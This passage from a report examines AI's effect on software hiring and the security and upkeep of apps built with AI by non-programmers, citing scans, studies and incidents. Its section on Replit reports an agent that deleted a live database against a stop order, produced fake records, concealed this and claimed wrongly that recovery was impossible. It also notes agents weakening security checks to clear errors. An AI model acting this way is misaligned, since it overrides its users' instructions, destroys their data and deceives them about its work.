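Job postings can fall much further than employment because they count openings. Suppose a firm has 100 developers, loses ten a year and normally hires ten to replace them. If it decides that 95 are enough, it hires five that year. Its openings have halved, but its workforce has shrunk by only 5%. If it usually recruits graduates, they bear the entire cut. This happens whether the firm cuts back because of AI, a higher interest rate or a bad year for sales.

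People starting their careers do seem to have done worst. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 study of job advertisements by Westby, Modestino and Cheng, which found a weaker market for junior software roles. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of US workers. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown.

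The Stanford economists then looked across all occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to employment in less exposed jobs, after the economists removed changes that affected a whole firm. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do the work for them rather than to help them do it.

Freelance work has also weakened. Fiverr, a marketplace for small freelance jobs, had 21.9% fewer active buyers in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue fell 15.5%. Its management partly blamed AI for lower demand in the kinds of work easiest to automate. Upwork, a competitor whose clients tend to buy larger projects, lost only 4.1% of its active clients and reported growing demand for AI-related work. Malo and colleagues caution that both sites sell many services besides programming.

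Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared freelance postings for jobs that AI can easily do, including writing and programming, with postings for jobs that need manual skills. In the months after ChatGPT's release, postings for the first group fell about 21% relative to the second. A general slump would presumably have affected both. The postings don't show whether customers used a chatbot for the work instead, gave it to their own staff or stopped wanting it.

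More programmers may be working alone. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 10.5% of respondents gave their organisation's size as "just me", up from 3.9% a year earlier. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) suggests that people may be using AI agents to run a company by themselves. It also mentions layoffs and long job searches, which would lead people to give the same answer. The share who described themselves as freelance, contract or self-employed hardly changed, so the rise may partly reflect a change in who answered or how they read the question.

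### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

Economists who doubt that AI caused much of the fall in hiring have three other explanations, all of which fit the timing of the first stage of the fall. One is the rise in US interest rates, which the Federal Reserve held near zero until March 2022 and had raised above 5% by mid-2023. Many software firms lose money for years before making a profit, so they depend on investors, who are less willing to wait when they can earn 5% on government debt.

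Firms had also hired far more people than usual during the pandemic, when customers moved online. Software job postings in early 2022 were more than double their level two years earlier. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT was released, Meta announced that it would cut 11,000 jobs.

The third explanation is a tax rule. Until 2022, US firms could deduct developers' pay from their taxable income in the year they paid it. From then on, a 2017 law required them to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. A firm that earned $1 million in revenue and spent it all on developers in the United States could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed $189,000 in tax (21% of $900,000) despite having no profit. The deductions caught up over the next five years if spending stayed the same, so the rule hurt new and fast-growing firms most. Congress restored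 the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025.

The tools available at the time are another reason to doubt that AI explains the early fall in postings. In 2023 and 2024, most programmers who used AI had autocomplete or a chatbot. The gains in the Copilot trials were moderate and uncertain, and METR's first trial measured a slowdown. Postings went up when much better agents arrived.

The tax rule and the over-hiring mainly affected technology firms, however, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors got similar results when they left those firms out. They also saw the same pattern among young customer-service staff, whose pay the tax rule didn't affect. Because they removed changes common to a whole firm, higher interest rates could not have produced their result by making firms cut all staff equally. Higher rates could still have produced it if firms responded by cutting only their junior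 developers.

A modest gain in productivity could also have had a large effect on hiring if it led managers to leave a few vacancies unfilled, as in the example of the firm with 100 developers. Managers may even do this because they expect gains that haven't arrived. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% of those whose organisations used AI said it had. For the coming year, 39% expect a decline. These answers cover all staff, not just programmers.

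AI probably had almost no part in the fall before ChatGPT, and interest rates, over-hiring and tax probably explain much of what followed. AI has probably also reduced openings for beginners and for freelancers who do small, routine jobs, though by how much is uncertain. The other causes have since weakened. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, the tax deduction is back, and firms have had four years to shed the staff they hired in the boom. If those were the main causes, hiring of junior developers should recover even as agents improve. The 16% rise in postings since January 2025 is consistent with that, but the figure doesn't separate junior jobs from senior ones.

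## Reliability, security and upkeep of software built by non-programmers

A firm that builds a tool instead of buying one must also maintain it. When a manager builds a tool by describing it to an AI, staff will report some faults, such as wrong leave balances, but a security hole draws no complaints until someone exploits it. Outsiders can look for security holes without the maker's help, so most of the evidence on how these tools fail is about security.

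### One mistake in thousands of apps

Years before chatbots could write code, people who couldn't program made phone apps on websites that let them combine ready-made parts, such as a log-in form or a map. In *The Rise of the Citizen Developer* (2018), Oltrogge, Derr and colleagues studied the security of these "online app generators". They searched 2.29 million free Android apps from Google Play for the traces that each generator leaves in its apps. At least 255,216 of the apps, or 11%, came from a generator, and five generators made 73% of those.

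The researchers then made test apps with the 13 most popular generators and compared them with ten apps from each, randomly chosen from the store. Eleven of the 13 put the same code into every app, whatever parts the customer had chosen, and changed only the settings. With these generators, an app that only displayed "Hello World" requested between 7 and 21 permissions, including access to the camera and the user's location.

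All 13 generators had at least one well-known type of security flaw, and paid generators were no safer than free ones. Apps from one generator, Seattle Cloud, let other apps on the same phone read their files, which could include users' passwords. Oltrogge and colleagues found this flaw in all 60,314 Seattle Cloud apps in their collection.

Ordinary app developers make these mistakes too, but a generator could repeat them in many apps rather than one, and its customers could neither see nor repair the code. Fixing the generator could also have protected thousands of customers who had never heard of the problem.

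Applications made with the same AI app builder can contain the same mistakes because they share an AI model, default settings and often a database service, even though the builder writes different code for each customer.

### Scans of applications built with AI

Three of the four main scans came from companies with something to sell. Palmer, who wrote *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), worked for Replit and scanned applications made with its competitor Lovable. Escape, which published *Methodology*, sells security scanners. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports on a scan by Red Access, an Israeli security firm. Deng, Fan and Meng, who ran the fourth scan for *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), had no obvious product to promote, although Fan works for Microsoft.

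| Scan | What it covered | How the scanners chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 Lovable applications | Lovable's own showcase | 170 (10.3%) exposed users' data |
| Escape, autumn 2025 | 5,600 applications, mostly from Lovable | Showcases, Reddit posts, an index of internet hosts | Over 2,000 flaws and 400 exposed keys or passwords |
| Red Access, May 2026 | 380,000 public "assets" from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify | Anything the firm could reach | About 5,000 (1.3%) held sensitive company data |
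| Deng and colleagues, June 2026 | 200 live web applications | At random from 984 | 182 (91%) had at least one flaw |

The shares run from 1% to 91% largely because the scanners counted different things. Red Access counted only sensitive data that anyone could open. Palmer tested for one kind of flaw, and only on home pages. Deng and colleagues read the code and counted every flaw that an attacker could use, including minor ones. Escape didn't report what share of the applications it scanned had a flaw. It avoided health and education sites and ran only gentle tests, so it probably missed many problems.

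Red Access's numbers are the least reliable. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, citing WIRED, describes over 5,000 applications with almost no access controls, nearly 2,000 of which seemed to expose private data. Axios opened several itself and found a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's conversations with its customers. Replit replied that public applications are meant to be accessible. Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 added that the owners of two applications had deliberately made them public. According to Red Access, some of the app-building tools made applications public by default.

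Deng and colleagues' scan is the most careful. They started with GitHub projects that carried traces of Claude Code or Lovable, and kept those in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines. Four AI auditors then examined each sampled application. A flaw counted only if two researchers independently concluded that an attacker could use it. The researchers confirmed 1,186 flaws, about six per application, and rated two-thirds of them high or critical in severity.

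People who publish their code on GitHub are probably more technical than most of Lovable's customers. The audit also had no comparison group of hand-written applications, and it might find flaws in most small websites that people wrote themselves. The 91% therefore measures how insecure these applications were, but it is weak evidence of whether AI made them worse.

Broken access control was the most common type of flaw, found in 64% of the applications. It means the software doesn't properly check whether someone may see or change a record. Injection, where software treats text from a user as a command, was second at 54%, followed by faulty checks of who the user is at 52%. Larger applications had more flaws in total, but applications with up to 5,000 lines of code had about four times as many flaws per line as those with over 20,000.

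### How the flaws get in

Deng and colleagues traced each flaw through its project's history. They attributed 63% to gaps in knowledge, where neither the user nor the agent recognised what security required. Another 23% arose because getting the application to work took priority over making it safe. These included 100 flaws that appeared when an agent removed an error by weakening a security check, which looks the same to a vibe coder as a proper repair.

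The remaining 13.5% were memory lapses. In one live application, the agent had left a note to add password checking later, but nobody did, so the log-in page accepted any password.

Asking a coding agent for secure software helps reduce security flaws. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had an agent build six applications twice, adding a list of security requirements to the second request. Confirmed flaws fell from 51 to 24, and none of those left was of high or critical severity. The agent built each version only once, so luck could explain part of the difference, but the second version had fewer flaws in all six cases, which would happen about once in 64 tries if the list made no difference.

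A manager wouldn't know what to put on such a list, but a builder could add one to every customer's request. That alone would not be enough. Deng and colleagues tested better prompts, stronger models and agents with extra security safeguards, and found that these reduced the flaws but did not eliminate them. In *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), Invicti, another security firm, tested over 20,000 applications that it had generated itself. It found that security had improved since the early days of AI code, but that several weaknesses were still very common.

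### Lovable's access-control flaw

Applications made with Lovable run mostly in the user's browser and can fetch data directly from a database, which in 2025 was usually hosted by the company Supabase. The data is safe only if the database has correct "row-level security", rules that set which records each person may read or change. Without these rules, a tool for requesting leave could show employees only their own requests on the screen while the database let anyone read all requests.

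On 20 March 2025, Palmer found this fault in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that exposed the e-mail addresses of about 500 users. Palmer reported it publicly, and Lovable denied there was a problem. The next day, Palmer and a colleague scanned the showcase and e-mailed Lovable the results. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and access keys for paid services, which strangers could have used at the owner's expense. Lovable acknowledged the e-mail but, according to Palmer, never followed up. On 14 April, an engineer with no connection to Replit posted about finding people's debts and home addresses on the same showcase. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that finding them took 47 minutes.

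Ten days later, Lovable introduced a security scan. Palmer found that it checked only whether an application had any access rules, not whether they were correct. In late May, Palmer could still read Linkable's data and could also add a record marked as paid.

Palmer then listed the flaw in a public catalogue of security problems. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the copy of the entry kept by the Spanish government agency INCIBE, gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the official US record, marks it as disputed because Lovable says each customer is responsible for protecting their own application's data. Yet in April Lovable had told users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while suggesting a human security review for sensitive data. After Palmer's report, it admitted it was "not yet where we want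 to be" on security.

Lovable has since improved the scan, and *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a version that uses language models to find problems and can fix them automatically. But in April 2026 a user showed that a free account could open the code and chat history of other people's public projects. The Stack's *Lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* reports that earlier warnings had led to no action because the outside firm handling them thought the chats were meant to be visible. Many customers had thought that "public" applied only to the finished application, according to the statement in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*. Lovable had closed off the chats earlier but reopened them by mistake in February. Customers' own security settings could not have prevented the exposure, because the mistake was in Lovable's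 service.

### The Replit agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for business-software companies, spent several days building an application with Replit's agent and posted about it on X. After Lemkin told the agent to stop making changes, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. According to Cito and Bork, the agent also produced fake records and concealed what it had done. It also wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

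Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating agents' development databases from live ones, and promised a mode for discussing plans without changing any code. Professional teams have long kept the two databases apart because programmers make mistakes too. The separation prevents an agent from deleting live data even if it disobeys a clear order in English, as Lemkin's did.

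Two months earlier, Masad had criticised Lovable, arguing that a tool that makes it easy to publish an application should also make it hard to expose data by accident.

### Whether the code becomes harder to change

Even a secure tool needs changing, often by someone who didn't make it. *Echoes of AI* tested whether building software with AI makes it harder for others to change, in an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. The researchers published their plan in advance, which kept them from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these versions at random and developed it further without AI.

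People who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as those who inherited code written without AI, and their finished work was of similar quality. Any difference was too small for the experiment to detect. In the first stage, the median participant with AI finished in 31% less time, and working faster did not seem to make the code harder for the next programmer to work with.

A 2026 study by He and co-authors, separate from their work on the company that tried to double its output, suggests the opposite. It compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. According to Malo and colleagues, its main result was an initial gain in development speed and a lasting rise in code complexity. Complexity here is roughly the number of different routes a program can take. If the leave tool treats half-days, cancellations and part-time staff as three separate yes-or-no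 cases, a programmer may have to think about eight combinations before changing anything.

Both results could be right. The experiment tested one feature and one handover, while the Cursor study followed whole projects for months, long enough for small complications to build up. The experiment also took place in late 2024, when few participants would have used coding agents, which write far more code at a time. The Cursor study is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent for years, but it measured complexity automatically, and a more complex program is not always harder to change.

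Neither study covers people who build software but can't read code. They will ask an agent to make changes, so complexity matters to them only if it causes the agent to fail. The FlowCheck tests, in which AI systems broke applications while changing them, suggest that it sometimes will.

### The people who maintain free code

Applications built with AI still depend on code that other people wrote and gave away. Most of the applications in Deng and colleagues' collection use React, a free set of components for building web pages, and a typical project also uses many smaller packages. Volunteers or small teams maintain a lot of these, and they benefit when programmers read their instructions, report bugs, donate or pay for a premium version.

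Koren and colleagues (2026) use a theoretical model to predict that AI will increase the use of free software packages while reducing the bug reports and income their maintainers receive. An AI agent can choose a package, install it and write the code that uses it, so the person who benefits may never learn the package's name. In the model, some maintainers then quit, fewer people publish new packages, and the applications that rely on free code get worse.

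The nearest evidence on behaviour comes from Stack Overflow, which also relies on programmers' unpaid help. Malo and colleagues found 986 new questions there in September 2026, 99.1% below the 2022 level. The decline began years before ChatGPT, but other research found a further drop relative to similar forums after its release. But asking a question is different from supporting a package, and open-source projects that adopted Copilot in 2021 and 2022 gained contributors. Those contributors were programmers using autocomplete, who still had to know which packages their code relied on, a need that agents remove.

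### Who pays when a home-made tool fails

Security flaws sometimes harm the person who built the software. Cito and Bork describe Leonel Acevedo, who had no technical background and used AI tools to build an online service with paying customers. Attackers got around the subscription checks, used up Acevedo's paid access to other services and put junk data in the database.

When a non-programmer builds software inside a firm, much of the cost of a security failure falls on other people. In an invented example, a leave-request tool saves the manager who builds it sixteen hours a year, worth $1,280 at $80 an hour, but has a 3% chance each year of a leak that would cost the firm and its staff $50,000. The expected loss is $1,500 a year, more than the tool saves, so the office is better off without it. The manager still has a reason to build it, because he or she gets the time saved and would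 pay little of the cost of a leak. An interviewee in TechNadu's *Understanding Citizen Application Development Platforms, Their Security Risks* recalls a real leave-request application that exposed every employee's salary.

Software built by non-programmers can also stop working when its maker stops paying for the tool used to build it. Oltrogge and colleagues found that 5,137 of the 27,130 apps made with Biznessapps, a paid app generator, had expired (19%) because their makers no longer held a valid licence. People who had installed one of these apps could no longer use its functions.

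Firms try to limit these risks first by choosing which platforms staff may use. An approved platform can set safe defaults. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators stop Power Apps tools from combining company data with unapproved outside services. OutSystems says it applies more than 200 security and risk controls to every application automatically, according to TechTarget's *Developers must consider low-code app security*. Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach* reports that in May 2025 Lovable stopped its large corporate customers from making new projects public. But approval doesn't help with tools the IT department doesn't know about. Red Access found the exposed applications during an investigation for its clients into employees' unauthorised use of AI.

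The second measure is review. A spreadsheet that one person uses may not need any, but a tool that stores twenty people's sickness records does. AI has made the first pass much faster. Deng and colleagues' four audits took about 39 minutes of computing time per application in total, whereas commercial auditors have spent days on a single spreadsheet. The AI auditors' reports still needed an expert to check them, because only 56% of the reported flaws, after duplicates were removed, were real and usable by an attacker. A manager who got the unchecked list wouldn't know which flaws to ignore, and an agent that tried to fix all of them could break things that worked.

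Finally, firms can require every tool to have a named owner and a second person who knows the password, the supplier and what the tool is for. When the owner leaves, somebody has to take the tool over or shut it down, and administrators on platforms such as Microsoft's can transfer it. This rule will put some people off building tools, since a manager who has to find a deputy before publishing a leave tool may decide to stick with e-mail.
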